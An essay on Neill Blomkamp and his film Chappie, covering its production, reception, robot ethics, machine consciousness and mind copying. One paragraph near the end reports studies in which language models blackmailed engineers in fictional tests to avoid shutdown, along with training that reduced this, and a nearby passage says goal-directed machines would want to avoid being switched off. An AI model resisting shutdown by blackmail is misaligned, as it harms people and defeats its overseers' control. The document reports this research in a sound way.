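# Neill Blomkamp on machine consciousness in Chappie and AI in filmmaking

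## Blomkamp's career and the making of Chappie

Neill Blomkamp (born 1979) is a South African-Canadian film director who works mostly in science fiction. His third feature, *Chappie* (2015), follows a police robot that becomes conscious and grows up among criminals in Johannesburg over a few days. While promoting the film, he talked at length about whether a machine can be conscious, whether a conscious machine would turn on people, and how much its life would be worth compared with a human's. In July 2026 he released *Nightborne*, a short film in which every frame was made with a video generator.

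### From visual effects to District 9

Blomkamp grew up in Johannesburg under apartheid. His parents gave him a computer when he was 14, and he started making special effects on it. Two years later he met Sharlto Copley, a young producer who let him use the computers at Copley's production company in exchange for 3D work on pitches. Copley went on to star in *District 9* and to play Chappie. Blomkamp's family left for Vancouver when he was 17, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Blomkamp, Neill*, or 18, according to Talkhouse's *Neill Blomkamp*. At a press conference transcribed by Collider, he said the move sharpened his awareness of race because he could look back at South Africa with fresh eyes.

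Blomkamp attended film school in Vancouver, then worked there as an animator on television series including *Stargate SG-1* and *Dark Angel*. He wanted to direct commercials, and on the side he made short films that put computer-generated creatures into rough, hand-held footage. *Alive in Joburg* (2005) is a fake documentary about aliens stranded in Johannesburg. *Yellow* (2006), which Adidas paid for, is about a robot that escapes from the facility where it was built and hides among ordinary people. The shorts reached Peter Jackson, the director of *The Lord of the Rings*, who hired Blomkamp to direct a film adaptation of the video game *Halo*. When the funding fell through, Jackson instead produced *District 9* (2009), which expands *Alive in Joburg* into a story about the South African government confining the aliens to a camp.

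*District 9* cost $30 million, grossed about $211 million and earned four Academy Award nominations, including Best Picture. In the Los Angeles Times article *‘District 9’ director Neill Blomkamp says no to Hollywood* (2009), Blomkamp called the film "absolute popcorn" and estimated that it touched on 1% of the severity of its real subjects. He also said he did not want to make expensive films, because studios that spend heavily insist on sequels and remakes. His next film, *Elysium* (2013), in which the rich live on a space station above a ruined Earth, cost $115 million.

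*Chappie* followed in 2015. Blomkamp then turned away from the studios for a while. *Neill Blomkamp Goes Experimental with Oats Studios* (Failes, 2017) dates the launch of his Vancouver company, Oats Studios, to mid-2017. Oats released experimental shorts online to test which ideas might work as feature films. He returned to large productions with *Gran Turismo* (2023), a racing drama that he directed but did not write.

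### Tetra Vaal

The robot in *Chappie* is about a decade older than the film. Blomkamp remembers designing it in about 2003 for a short called *Tetra Vaal*, and SlashFilm's *Neill Blomkamp's 'Chappie' Based On Short 'Tetra Vaal'* also dates the short to 2003. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction and the usual filmographies list it under 2004. He most likely made it in 2003 and released it in 2004.

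*Tetra Vaal* is a mock advertisement for a fictional company of the same name. The Portland Mercury described the company's product as a robot that can replace flesh-and-blood police officers. The robot walks the streets of a poor South African neighbourhood. In one shot it shelters behind a wall, swings round to return fire and ducks back. Blomkamp meant the piece for a showreel to get work in advertising. He later admitted that a fake Gatorade commercial would have served him better, but he "just wanted to see a police robot in Africa."

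He did all of it on a home computer. He could not afford motion capture, which records an actor's movements with sensors, so he used a library of recordings of people walking and jumping, which he says he stole. He then filmed empty streets, leaving space in each frame for the robot. For the shot behind the wall, he filmed himself and matched the robot to his movements frame by frame.

*Chappie* kept much of this. The manufacturer is called Tetravaal, the story again involves policing in South Africa, and the robot still has upright, rabbit-like ears, which Blomkamp took from Briareos, a cyborg in Masamune Shirow's Japanese comic *Appleseed*. In 2013 he told an interviewer that the new film was "basically based on" the short.

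He gave a different account two years later. While writing the droids for *Elysium*, he was listening to Die Antwoord, a South African rap duo, and one night he imagined the two of them raising one of those robots. He remembered only then that he had already done a police robot, and he borrowed the name. The two accounts fit together well enough, with the look and setting coming from the short and the story from the band. But this means *Chappie* started from a comic situation rather than a thesis about artificial intelligence.

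### Making the film

Blomkamp and his wife, the screenwriter Terri Tatchell, wrote the script in two weeks. Ninja and Yolandi Visser of Die Antwoord play versions of themselves a few years after their career has collapsed, so Ninja wears unsold merchandise with his own face on it. Blomkamp did not especially want to return to South Africa after *District 9* and tried a draft set in North America, but Die Antwoord seemed out of place there, so he moved the story back. The main shoot ran from October 2013 to February 2014 on real locations in Johannesburg. Blomkamp let the duo decorate their gang's hideout themselves, which annoyed his production designers.

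Copley played Chappie on set in a grey suit, opposite the other actors. The film's visual effects supervisor, Chris Harvey, said that animators watched Copley's performance and built the robot's movements over it by hand, without motion capture, though accounts of the film often credit that technique. Blomkamp called this the *Tetra Vaal* process on a massive scale, with about 200 artists and close to a thousand shots. The robot's face barely moves, so the animators had to convey feeling with the ears and a few changes around the eyes. Wētā Workshop, the New Zealand effects company, designed and built physical versions of Chappie and a life-sized prop of his rival, the Moose, which deliberately refers to ED-209, the clumsy armed robot in *RoboCop* (1987).

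### The story

Johannesburg has bought a squadron of Scouts, autonomous police robots that Deon Wilson (Dev Patel) designed for the company Tetravaal. His colleague Vincent Moore (Hugh Jackman), a former soldier, has built the Moose, a heavily armed machine that a human steers through a headset, and he resents that the police do not want it. At home Deon finishes a program that he believes will give a robot a mind like a person's. His chief executive refuses to let him test it, so he steals a Scout that the company has condemned because a grenade fused its battery to its chassis. Ninja, Yolandi and their partner Amerika then kidnap him because they owe a gangster 20 million rand and want a robot for a robbery. Deon loads his program into the broken Scout at gunpoint, and the robot, which Yolandi names Chappie, wakes up as frightened and ignorant as a small child.

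Yolandi mothers him, Ninja trains him as a gangster and Deon tries to teach him to be good. Chappie's battery will last only days, and Ninja tricks him into the robbery by falsely promising that the money will buy him a new body. Meanwhile Vincent uses a virus to shut down every Scout in the city, which sets off a crime wave and gives him a chance to get the Moose deployed. Tetravaal sends it to destroy Chappie. Yolandi dies in the fight and Deon is fatally wounded, but Chappie has converted a Moose headset into a device that reads out a mind. He moves Deon's mind into a spare robot, and Deon moves Chappie's into another. In the last scene, a robot carrying a stored copy of Yolandi's mind opens its eyes.

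### Four ideas behind the arguments

*Consciousness* means having experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the creature or machine. Blomkamp usually calls this "sentience".

Blomkamp uses *strong AI* to mean a machine with a mind like a human's. He looks for originality as the sign of it, and at the Collider press conference he described a machine that could have a thought nobody had had before, paint a painting or write a poem. He contrasted it with weak AI, which follows a list of rules, however long. Originality is an ability, so a machine might conceivably have it without being conscious, that is, without experiencing anything.

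The *Singularity* is a predicted point after which machines improve themselves so fast that they far surpass human intelligence. In *Neill Blomkamp’s futurist fixation*, Taylor (2015) raised with Blomkamp the version described by the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil, who expects it by 2045.

A being has *moral status* if it counts for its own sake, so that others owe it consideration. In the film, Vincent cuts off Chappie's arm with an angle grinder while Chappie begs him to stop. Vincent has certainly damaged company property, but whether he has also wronged Chappie depends on whether Chappie has moral status.

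### Reception

*Chappie* opened at number one in the United States, on a poor weekend for cinemas. According to The Numbers' *Chappie (2015)*, it took $13.3 million in its first three days, less than half of what *Elysium* took, and ticket sales fell by 57% the next weekend. It ended with $31.6 million in the United States and $105.0 million worldwide, 2.1 times its production budget of $49 million. But cinemas keep a large part of the ticket price and the budget does not include marketing, so the theatrical run probably made little or no profit. Blomkamp had written the story as a trilogy, and he later confirmed that the box office results had ended any chance of a sequel.

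*Chappie* did worse with critics than at the box office. On Rotten Tomatoes, 32% of its 228 reviews are positive, and its audience score is 56%. The site's summary of the reviews credits Blomkamp with "big ideas and visual panache" but faults the storytelling. Jake Coyle of the Associated Press complained that the film's logic disintegrates and becomes "increasingly farcical".

| Film | Budget | Worldwide gross | Positive reviews |
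|---|---|---|---|
| *District 9* (2009) | $30 million | $210.8 million | 90% |
| *Elysium* (2013) | $115 million | $286.1 million | 65% |
| *Chappie* (2015) | $49 million | $105.0 million | 32% |
| *Gran Turismo* (2023) | $60 million | $122.1 million | 65% |

### "It's not about AI"

Blomkamp was still upset two years later. In the 2017 Den of Geek interview *Looking back at Chappie, with director Neill Blomkamp*, he called the experience "unbelievably painful" because he thought he had got this film right, unlike *Elysium*. His main complaint was that critics had taken *Chappie* for a film about artificial intelligence. He said that *Ex Machina*, another robot film of the period, is about AI, whereas his own is about what it means to be sentient, whatever the sentient thing is made of. He chose a robot because it was an easier way to ask whether some other conscious being matters less than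 a human, to which his answer was "an obvious no".

Blomkamp also defended the film's tone. He thought that addressing such questions directly risked being pretentious, so he wrapped them in what he called a "farcical giant joke". In his view, reviewers who found the result uneven had missed that the joke and the seriousness belonged together. By that reasoning, Coyle noticed the farce but mistook it for a flaw. Blomkamp acknowledged that his own directing might be why people missed the connection.

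One scholar, du Plooy (2024), defends Blomkamp in *‘Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert’*, arguing that critics misread the film's irony and that its human characters are deliberately flat so that viewers will side with the robot. This reading is plausible, but it is not independent evidence of what Blomkamp intended, because du Plooy relies on the same 2017 interview. The article also credits Blomkamp with a remark about nature versus nurture that the interviewer made, though Blomkamp then agreed with it.

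Blomkamp was saying similar things when the film came out, which makes all this hard to dismiss as an excuse for a flop. In an interview published two days before the American release, he told Taylor that he was interested in AI anyway and it found its way into *Chappie*, rather than being something he researched after deciding to make the film. Powell, in *The Revealingly Flawed AI of "Chappie"*, quotes him as saying that AI "to some degree takes a back seat" and "I'll bend the topic to make the story work better". He added that he was not making "hardcore science fiction".

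Still, Blomkamp goes too far when he says the film is "not about AI". During the same publicity tour he described it as being about "an artificial intelligence baby essentially", and he told the Collider press conference that Vincent was always meant to oppose AI as a trespass on God's territory. That conflict was in the film from the first draft, so the film is partly about AI. He was more careful when he said he chose a robot because it made the question easier to ask.

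*Chappie* is therefore an unreliable guide to what Blomkamp thinks is technically possible, and his interviews are better evidence where the two conflict. Deon writes a conscious program by himself, apparently in one night, and Yolandi's mind fits on a flash drive, but these are plot conveniences. When Taylor asked whether Kurzweil's future might resemble the film, Blomkamp said no, because a real strong AI would be software copying itself from server to server, with little reason to look human. While making the film, he had also come to doubt that anyone could build a conscious machine.

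The film is a better guide to Blomkamp's values, because he repeats them outside it, most clearly his view that a conscious robot has worth. Deon's motives also seem close to Blomkamp's own. Patel kept asking him why Deon wants to create AI, whether from loneliness or a wish to play God. Blomkamp told Powell that he would do it himself without needing a reason, just to see what happened. He said the scene in which Deon asks his boss for a robot was "like asking for film money."

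## Police robots and how Chappie learns right from wrong

### Scouts and the Moose

The Scouts in *Chappie* chase and shoot gangsters without anyone steering them, but they have no feelings or opinions. RetroZap's scene-by-scene review of the film describes them as well short of artificial intelligence. Vincent controls everything the Moose does from Tetravaal's offices, through a headset that reads signals from his brain.

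To change a Scout's software, an engineer needs the guard key, a USB device that works on the whole fleet. Deon, an engineer, takes it to load his new program into the broken Scout that becomes Chappie. Vincent, another engineer, notices that the key and a Scout are missing, works out that Deon has them, hunts Chappie down and takes the key. He uses it to upload a virus that shuts down every Scout in Johannesburg, including Chappie, whom Deon has to repair.

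Vincent defends the Moose on moral grounds. He boasts on television that its operator is "a thinking, adaptable, humane, moral human being", and du Plooy points out that he means himself. After the Scouts shut down and the news shows a police robot helping with a robbery, Tetravaal's chief executive, Michelle Bradley, lets Vincent send the Moose after Chappie. He uses it to kill Amerika and Yolandi. Bradley authorised the mission, but Vincent had caused much of the emergency himself, and nobody supervised him once he put the headset on.

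So the film is not much of an argument for either design. Malle (2015), a psychologist who helps lead Brown University's research on robots and people, listed the mistakes that make the plot possible. Tetravaal keeps its master key in a storage locker with no checkout procedure, lets a man with a violent streak steer a lethal robot unsupervised, and cannot block a virus from reaching the entire fleet. A company could make these security and management mistakes with either kind of robot. But the shared key does make the Scouts worse in one way. Vincent uses it to remove a whole city's police at once, whereas he can attack only one place at a time with the Moose.

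Malle also objected to how the Scouts use force, arguing that a robot whose armour can stop bullets at close range has no need to shoot a gunman because it could walk up and take the gun away. RetroZap adds that the Scouts only fight gangs and never deal with ordinary residents. It says the gangs respond by looking for ways to switch the robots off or get one for themselves, which is how Deon comes to be kidnapped.

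### What Blomkamp thought of robot police

Blomkamp noticed that people's reactions to autonomous police robots depended on where they lived. He told the Collider press conference that the film's financiers saw the idea of using them in South Africa as pure satire. He thought "like 96%" of South Africans would call it a good idea, because a driver cannot bribe a robot with a few rand to get out of a speeding ticket. The figure was a guess, but his reason is easy to understand in a country where people expect the police to ask for bribes.

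The plot of his own film suggests a problem with that reason. A Scout cannot take a bribe, but somebody at Tetravaal holds the key to its software, and that person can be greedy or resentful. Robot police would move the opportunity for corruption from thousands of officers to a few engineers and managers. There would be fewer people to watch, but one dishonest person could do far more damage. Blomkamp did not discuss this trade-off at the press conference.

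Blomkamp was more uneasy about remote control. He struggled to grasp how someone in Nevada can fire a drone's weapons at people in the Middle East, and he told the Collider press conference that some of this went into Vincent and the Moose. He also wanted the robots' manufacturer to be Denel, South Africa's state-owned arms company, and spent six months with lawyers in Los Angeles and South Africa trying to arrange it. Some of his artists refused to work on any design with Denel's name on it. In the end he used a fictional company, Tetravaal.

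Blomkamp was mainly interested in the contrast between the cruelty of people and a "blank slate robot" that might turn out more humane than they are. He said that autonomous policing and warfare did not drive the film. This fits the film itself, little of which is about the Scouts. After the opening raids, they matter mostly because Vincent can switch them off.

### Chappie's upbringing

Chappie wakes up frightened and unable to speak. Deon and Yolandi calm him and teach him his first words. He learns by copying whoever is in front of him, as a child does but much faster. Du Plooy sees this as a homage to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who suggested building a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it.

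Deon's program evidently gives Chappie a temperament as well as an ability to learn. He flinches from danger before anyone has taught him to, wants to please people, and soon has moods.

Deon introduces himself as Chappie's maker, encourages him to read and paint, and makes him promise to commit no crimes. He also tells Chappie that many people will say what he can't do and that he "must never listen". The two lessons conflict, since the promise also limits what Chappie can do. Deon presumably means that Chappie should ignore everyone's prohibitions except Deon's, which is a difficult distinction for someone a few days old.

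Ninja throws Deon out of the hideout and starts teaching Chappie himself. He leaves Chappie in a rival gang's territory to toughen him up. People there recognise him as a police robot and set him on fire with a petrol bomb, and then Vincent catches him and cuts off his arm. When Chappie gets home, Amerika fits a new arm and Yolandi reassures him. She has read him a picture book about a black sheep and uses it to teach him that what is inside him makes him special. Ninja wins him back by teaching him martial arts, how to use weapons and how to walk like a gangster.

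But Chappie will not help with the robbery. One of his lines, as Movie Mistakes records it, is "I can't shoot people. Chappie no crimes." Ninja has trained him to fight and still can't use him, so he works on what Chappie believes:

- **The cars.** Ninja says that the people driving certain expensive cars stole them from "Daddy", meaning Ninja. Chappie drags the drivers out and takes the cars, which the gang trades for weapons.
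- **The knives.** Chappie refuses to use a gun because guns hurt people. Ninja and Amerika tell him that knives only make people go "sleepy weepy".
- **The new body.** Ninja shows him a dead dog, says that he can be the live dog or the dead dog, and tells him that his battery is about to run out. He promises that the money from the robbery will buy a replacement body.

Chappie is told, truthfully, that his battery is running out. Deon put him in a condemned robot and has no solution, so Chappie turns against his teacher, who had been honest with him about everything else. During the robbery, Chappie stabs a guard and is horrified to see that the man is in pain and afraid.

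### How he does harm while keeping his promise

Chappie has promised not to steal, but he believes the cars belong to Ninja, so he thinks he is only taking them back. He has also decided not to hurt people, but he believes a knife puts them to sleep, so he can stab someone without thinking he has broken that rule. His values and reasoning are sound in both cases, but Ninja has given him false information. If a man tricked a child into doing the same things, a court would hold the man responsible.

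This was close to the theme Blomkamp described to Powell, which was putting a "clean uncorrupted piece of sentience" into a world that wants to "deceive you and manipulate you". A robot that can be deceived is also a more interesting danger than one with bad values, because stricter rules would not help, since Ninja could have lied his way around any further prohibitions Deon added.

The example has two problems, though. Malle argued that a robot that knows a heist is a crime would also know that smashing a car and throwing a person around are crimes. The lie about who owns the cars also doesn't excuse the violence against the drivers. Du Plooy partly explains the violence by noting that the gang also tells Chappie the drivers are bad people who deserve punishment, but someone who had absorbed Deon's rule against harm should still have balked.

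The other problem is that the order of events makes Chappie's intelligence inconsistent. Before the robbery, he uses the internet to teach himself enough neuroscience to turn a Moose headset into a device for copying minds. He then stabs a guard because he believes knives put people to sleep. The plot doesn't explain why he would look up the brain but not knives, though one could argue that he trusts Ninja too much to check, as children do with their parents.

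Malle suggested a method that would have helped Chappie. Programmers would set a few basic norms, such as preventing harm and showing respect, and the robot would learn the rest from the community around it. If one person taught it to share and another taught it to steal, it would ask the community at large which teacher was legitimate. Almost anyone outside the gang could have told Chappie that knives hurt people. But the method relies on the community being decent, and Chappie's first encounter with the community at large was the petrol bomb attack. Malle himself worried that robots would learn people's hatred of outsiders.

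Chappie also breaks his rule against violence knowingly, so false beliefs don't account for everything he does. After Yolandi's death, grieving and angry, he goes to Tetravaal, breaks Vincent's arm and throws him against the ceiling, all while telling him that there must be no violence. He still follows Deon's teaching enough to stop before killing Vincent, and then says "I forgive you, bad man" to his unconscious body.

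### Nature versus nurture

In the 2017 Den of Geek interview, Blomkamp listed "the nature versus nurture discussion" among the things *Chappie* is about. Szollosy (2015), a robotics researcher at the University of Sheffield who reviewed the film for the British Psychological Society, thought Blomkamp sided firmly with nurture and treated violence as something people learn. He enjoyed the film as a fable about human violence, but thought it offered little insight into AI and might not have needed a robot.

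Seth Fletcher was less convinced in Scientific American's *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence*. He granted that a generous viewer could take the moral to be that robots become whatever people make them, since Chappie turns criminal under the gang and improves under Deon. But he thought a larger theme undercut that moral. Nearly every human in the film is rotten, while Chappie is innocent and honest by nature, which reverses the usual formula to "humans evil, robots good". Fletcher found that a nice change for Hollywood but too simple to count as an argument about AI.

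Fletcher is right that the two themes conflict. Deon tells Chappie "You are made for good", and if Chappie starts out good, his kindness is not evidence of what a good upbringing does. Blomkamp's remark that a blank slate robot would probably be "more human than the humans around them" has the same problem, because a truly blank slate would have no such tendency. But the humans are not quite as uniform as Fletcher suggests, since Yolandi, an armed robber, is also the person who teaches Chappie most about kindness.

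du Plooy would reply that the lopsidedness is ironic and deliberate. Audiences arrive expecting to side with people against machines, and Blomkamp gets them to side with a machine against people. By the time Chappie is beating Vincent, they are cheering on a robot that preaches non-violence with its fists, and du Plooy thinks they should find this uncomfortable. That is a good account of the scene, and it shows that Chappie does not stay innocent. It also explains why Blomkamp might have wanted such unpleasant humans. But it doesn't answer Fletcher's complaint, because a film can be ironic about human goodness and still be confused about where Chappie's goodness comes from.

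### Would a conscious machine be hostile?

Fletcher gathered from Blomkamp's interviews that he considered the fear of robots overblown. At the Collider press conference, a reporter asked Blomkamp whether he had always meant to show robots enriching human life. He said he had, and argued that because evolution turned carbon and water into creatures that can think, nothing in physics stops those creatures from building a better mind out of something else. He added that there is a lot of evidence that altruism and empathy help a species survive. He therefore saw the robot that starts a nuclear war as only one possibility, and thought a built mind might instead "empathize to a far greater degree than we can" and feel a wider range of emotions.

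This claim seems right about what is possible, but it is much weaker as a prediction. Biologists usually explain altruism by the conditions in which animals evolved. An animal that helps its relatives helps copies of its own genes, and one that helps a neighbour may get help in return. A machine has no such evolutionary history. Its designers might give it empathy, or train it on human behaviour until it picks some up, but it won't have empathy just because empathy helped apes survive and reproduce. Evolution also made people ruthless towards rival groups, so even a machine that inherited our instincts would not be safe.

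The same point counts against the assumption that a machine would want to dominate us, since it would not inherit greed or rivalry either. Malle expected robots to follow moral norms more consistently than humans do, because robots would have no selfish needs that conflict with those norms.

Blomkamp also links greater intelligence with greater empathy, but a mind can have one without the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could devote itself to curing diseases or to counting grains of sand. Some philosophers disagree because they think a sufficiently rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom's thesis implies that an intelligent machine won't necessarily be kind, but it doesn't show that machines will have bad goals, because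 it is only about which combinations are possible.

A machine doesn't have to be hostile to be dangerous, either. Du Plooy quotes the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who compares the danger to the way people treat ants, which we don't hate but destroy without a thought when they are in the way of a building. Blomkamp was arguing against the idea of a robot that declares war, which is easier to dismiss. His own film has a better example in Chappie, who wishes nobody harm when he joins the robbery. He wants to stay alive, and almost any machine with a goal would have some reason to want that, since it can't achieve much once it is switched off.

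If neither evolution nor intelligence supplies a machine's values, its makers and teachers have to, and there is some evidence on how well this works. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) experimented on language models made by their employer, Anthropic, which had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training a model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations only reduced its misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for the model and stories about AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. These results are encouraging for Deon's use of books to teach Chappie. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability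 team priorities update*, wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape a model's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The blackmail tests also measured whether a model would choose to do something wrong, whereas Chappie already knew that he shouldn't hurt people, and why, but needed someone to tell him the truth about what a knife does.

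## Whether a machine can be conscious and a mind can be moved

### Deon's program

Powell sorts films about thinking machines into three classes. In the first, a machine can be conscious only if part of it is human, as in *RoboCop*. In the second, machines imitate people well but lack a soul, as in the *Terminator* films. In the third, consciousness is a programming problem that somebody can solve. Powell puts *Chappie* in this class with *Her* and *Short Circuit*, which fits because Deon needs only a program to make Chappie conscious.

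Deon doesn't seem to understand what he has made. When Chappie finds out that his battery is dying, Deon tells him that he can't just have another body. In the dialogue that du Plooy quotes, Deon says "you cannot be copied because you are not data", and adds that nobody can move consciousness without knowing what it is. This is odd, because Deon brought Chappie to life by installing a file. Even if the program is like a musical score, which is not itself a performance, a second orchestra can play the same score. If the program produced a conscious mind once, then the program plus a record of everything Chappie has learned since should produce one very like him, and Chappie sets out to do more or less that.

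Szollosy, the British Psychological Society's reviewer, rejected the premise. He wrote that massive intelligence is not the same as emotional self-awareness, and that nobody can write consciousness into a .dat file. He is right about intelligence, and Deon makes this mistake when he sets out to build a machine that can judge art and gets one that is afraid to die. But Szollosy gave no argument for his claim about the file. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, a file could hold the instructions for it, and philosophers disagree about whether it is enough. Szollosy's better complaint was about the storytelling. He found Chappie's birth so miraculous that he could only take the robot as a symbol of something else.

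Powell also warned that people readily mistake lifelike things for conscious ones, as children do with a sock that has two buttons for eyes. Vincent similarly tells Chappie that a simple program makes him think he is real. Chappie answers that he *is* real, and Blomkamp plainly wants us to believe him. But an audience's sympathy would be poor evidence about a real robot, because a machine could beg for its arm without feeling anything.

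### Were they moved or copied?

Chappie tries his converted Moose headset on Yolandi first and shows her that it can read her consciousness. When he puts it on himself, it doesn't work. According to RetroZap, he then does more research online and records a backup of himself using an array of PlayStations.

Moving a mind takes it out of the old body and into the new one, while copying it leaves the original where it was. The difference is easy to miss in the film because the original body usually dies around the time of the transfer.

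Yolandi's is the clearest case of Chappie copying a mind rather than moving it. He records her mind during the test, but she still has it and lives on until the Moose kills her. He later loads the recording into a robot with a face like hers. The robot should remember trying on the headset, but not the robbery, the Moose's attack or her death. If Chappie had built the robot before the attack, there would have been two Yolandis, and Ninja would have had to work out which one was his partner.

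Deon's case looks more like a move. He is dying when Chappie reads his mind, and the robot wakes up immediately afterwards with nothing missing. Chappie uses a different headset at Tetravaal because the fight has destroyed the first one, but his technique had left Yolandi's mind in place. Unless Chappie changed the technique so that it erased whatever it read, the human Deon also kept his mind and died with it. Tasha Robinson, reviewing the film for The Dissolve, wondered why nobody thought of taking him to a hospital, which would be a serious oversight if the robot is only a copy.

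Chappie himself was software from the beginning. When Chappie's battery is almost empty, Deon sends Chappie's mind wirelessly to a nearby Scout. (RetroZap and du Plooy credit Chappie with this transfer.) A computer sends a file by making a copy at the other end, and the original remains until someone deletes it or the hardware fails. In Chappie's case, the battery runs out. If the backup he made earlier survived, someone could start up another Chappie, who would know nothing that had happened since that backup.

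So all three were probably copied, but it is harder to say whether they died. Many philosophers think that a person survives as long as their memories and character continue in the right way, which would make the robots Deon, Chappie and most of Yolandi. But this view runs into trouble if there are two copies. They can't both be the original, because they are two different individuals, and neither has the better claim. The British philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that we should care whether someone carries on with our memories and character, not whether they are the same person as us, so a copy will do. Others think that each of us is a living animal, in which case Deon and Yolandi are dead and Chappie has built two machines that remember being them. That view doesn't settle what happened to Chappie, because he was never an animal.

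Du Plooy asks whether Chappie brings Yolandi back for her sake or because he is lonely. If being copied isn't surviving, he can only have done it for himself, for Ninja or for the new Yolandi, because the original gains nothing. Du Plooy also points out that Yolandi was a violent criminal, and that the recording would preserve this along with her kindness.

### Problems with the headset

Robinson objected that consciousness apparently takes the same form in a human brain and a robot's, since one headset and one primitive program work on both. The objection is a good one even if a mind can run on either. Two computers can run the same game but store it in different ways, so a device that reads one may be useless on the other. Tetravaal also designed the headset to pick up an operator's commands. Much of a person's memory lies in the connections between brain cells, and signals for steering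 a robot would reveal very little of it.

Powell's main objection was about size. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and he cited an estimate that its total information content is 10<sup>42</sup> bits, far too much for a flash drive. He is right about the flash drive, but that number is misleading. It is close to the Bekenstein bound for a brain, which is the most information that physics allows in an object of that size and energy. Storing a mind would presumably not require a record of every particle. If a file used ten bytes for each connection, enough to note which neuron it leads to and roughly how strong it is, the whole brain would take up

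10<sup>14</sup> connections × 10 bytes = 10<sup>15</sup> bytes,

or one petabyte. That is a thousand one-terabyte drives, which a data centre could easily hold. The real requirement might be much larger if the chemistry inside each cell matters. Blomkamp himself spoke to Powell of having to save "petabytes of learned information", so he presumably knew that a flash drive wouldn't do.

Powell also disliked the lone genius trope, since real engineers don't solve a problem like this alone in a night. Blomkamp told him that Deon's solitude was partly economical storytelling and partly a comment on creative work. Powell suspected that such characters stand in for the artist's own loneliness, and replied that creating a conscious machine is a very different problem from writing a screenplay. The film has a second lone genius in Chappie, who is less than a week old when he works out how to record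 minds.

WIRED accused the film of mind–body dualism, the view that the mind is a separate thing from the body. Strictly speaking, the accusation is wrong, because the transfers only require that a mind is a pattern which different machines can run, and many materialists accept that. But Blomkamp treats the body as a container. Deon wakes up without a heartbeat, a stomach or skin and is immediately recognisable as himself, although much of what people feel depends on those things. Blomkamp also told Powell that his physical presence "doesn't really define me". The film would have been more interesting if Deon had found that his body did define him.

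### Adam

Two years later, in 2017, Blomkamp and his Oats Studios made a much bleaker version of the idea in *Adam: The Mirror* and *Adam: The Prophet*. These followed *Adam*, a short film Veselin Efremov made in June 2016 to demonstrate the Unity game engine, in which a man wakes up in horror to find himself in a mechanical body. According to Grebey's *'District 9' Director's New Short Features Existential Robot Horror*, Blomkamp consulted Efremov and decided to make the setting explicitly dystopian.

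A regime called the Consortium has put Adam in an artificial body as punishment. Sci-Fi Bulletin's *OATS Studio* explains that he learns the truth about himself only at the end of *The Mirror*. *The Prophet* follows a woman named Marian to a settlement that has given up all technology. Its leader turns out to be a robot under artificial skin.

Accounts differ on what the Consortium puts into the robots. Unity's *Neill Blomkamp and OATS Studios Release 'ADAM'* (2017) refers to prisoners whose consciousness has been transferred into "mechanical cyborgs". GamesRadar's *District 9's director just created an amazingly sinister short film* describes Adam as a human brain and consciousness trapped in a cyborg body. In Looper's *Watch Neill Blomkamp's Dystopian Short Film Adam*, his captors wipe his brain before they install it. The prisoners most likely keep their physical brains. Unity's wording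 fits this, since a cyborg is by definition partly alive, but it doesn't rule out a transfer of data.

If the brain goes in, Adam's case is closer to a transplant than to anything in *Chappie*, and there is no second Adam. Unlike Yolandi's robot, which has her memories but not her brain, a wiped prisoner would keep his brain and lose his memories. Anyone who thinks memory makes the person should therefore say that the Consortium has killed him. But it can't have wiped everybody completely, since TV Tropes notes that Marian's brother Jacob, whom the Consortium has also converted, still recognises her.

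The horror in *Adam* was already in Efremov's original, so it isn't evidence that Blomkamp had turned against mind transfer. The two stories also differ in who chooses, because Chappie uses the technology to rescue people and the Consortium forces it on them.

### What Blomkamp believed in 2015

By the time *Chappie* came out, Blomkamp doubted its premise. He told WIRED UK that he had believed AI was entirely possible and no longer did. He was more hesitant with Taylor, saying that while making the film he had become unsure "in some spiritual sense" whether AI of the kind Kurzweil predicts could exist. When Taylor asked what had put him off, Blomkamp said that he was getting older, that he had seen "a lot of promises and not a lot of results", and that things get muddy once people cross into "God's work". His answer is honest, but it gives others little reason to change their minds because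 he mentioned no experiment or argument.

He made several other claims during the same publicity tour, and some are easier to combine than others:

- **Physics allows a conscious machine, but people may never build one.** He told the Collider press conference both things. They are consistent, because plenty of things that physics permits are beyond anyone's ability to make.
- **Physics allows a conscious machine, but consciousness is more than currents running through synapses.** He said this at the press conference too. It works if the missing ingredient is physical. The American philosopher John Searle held that brains produce consciousness through their particular biology and that running a program is not enough, although some other material might have the same powers. But if Blomkamp meant a spiritual ingredient, he undermined his own argument that engineers could repeat what evolution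 did.
- **Equations may not explain consciousness, but he would upload himself.** He told Powell "Yeah, absolutely!" when asked about putting his consciousness into a robot, and said that people who don't want to live forever "really weird me out". As a wish this is fine, since the question assumed that his consciousness would make the trip. As a plan it is reckless. If equations leave something out, a computer that runs a model of his brain might leave it out too, and the robot would talk like Blomkamp without experiencing anything.

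The most charitable reading is that Blomkamp, without defending a theory, thought conscious machines were possible in principle, suspected that nobody understood what they would require, and liked the idea of immortality enough not to worry about that.

### His forecast, eleven years later

Blomkamp went further in 2015, predicting that the Singularity would not come and that no machine in our lifetime would paint a meaningful picture, write a poem or tell a story. But he told Taylor that weak AI would be able to fake the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in written conversation, on roughly Kurzweil's timetable. He doubted that a machine could think of things humans don't.

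He was right about imitation, and it came sooner than he expected. Chatbots easily pass for people in short exchanges, though they learn from enormous amounts of text instead of following the hand-written rules he had in mind.

Blomkamp was wrong about new ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Surely nobody had thought of it before, and Blomkamp had counted having such a thought among the signs of strong AI.

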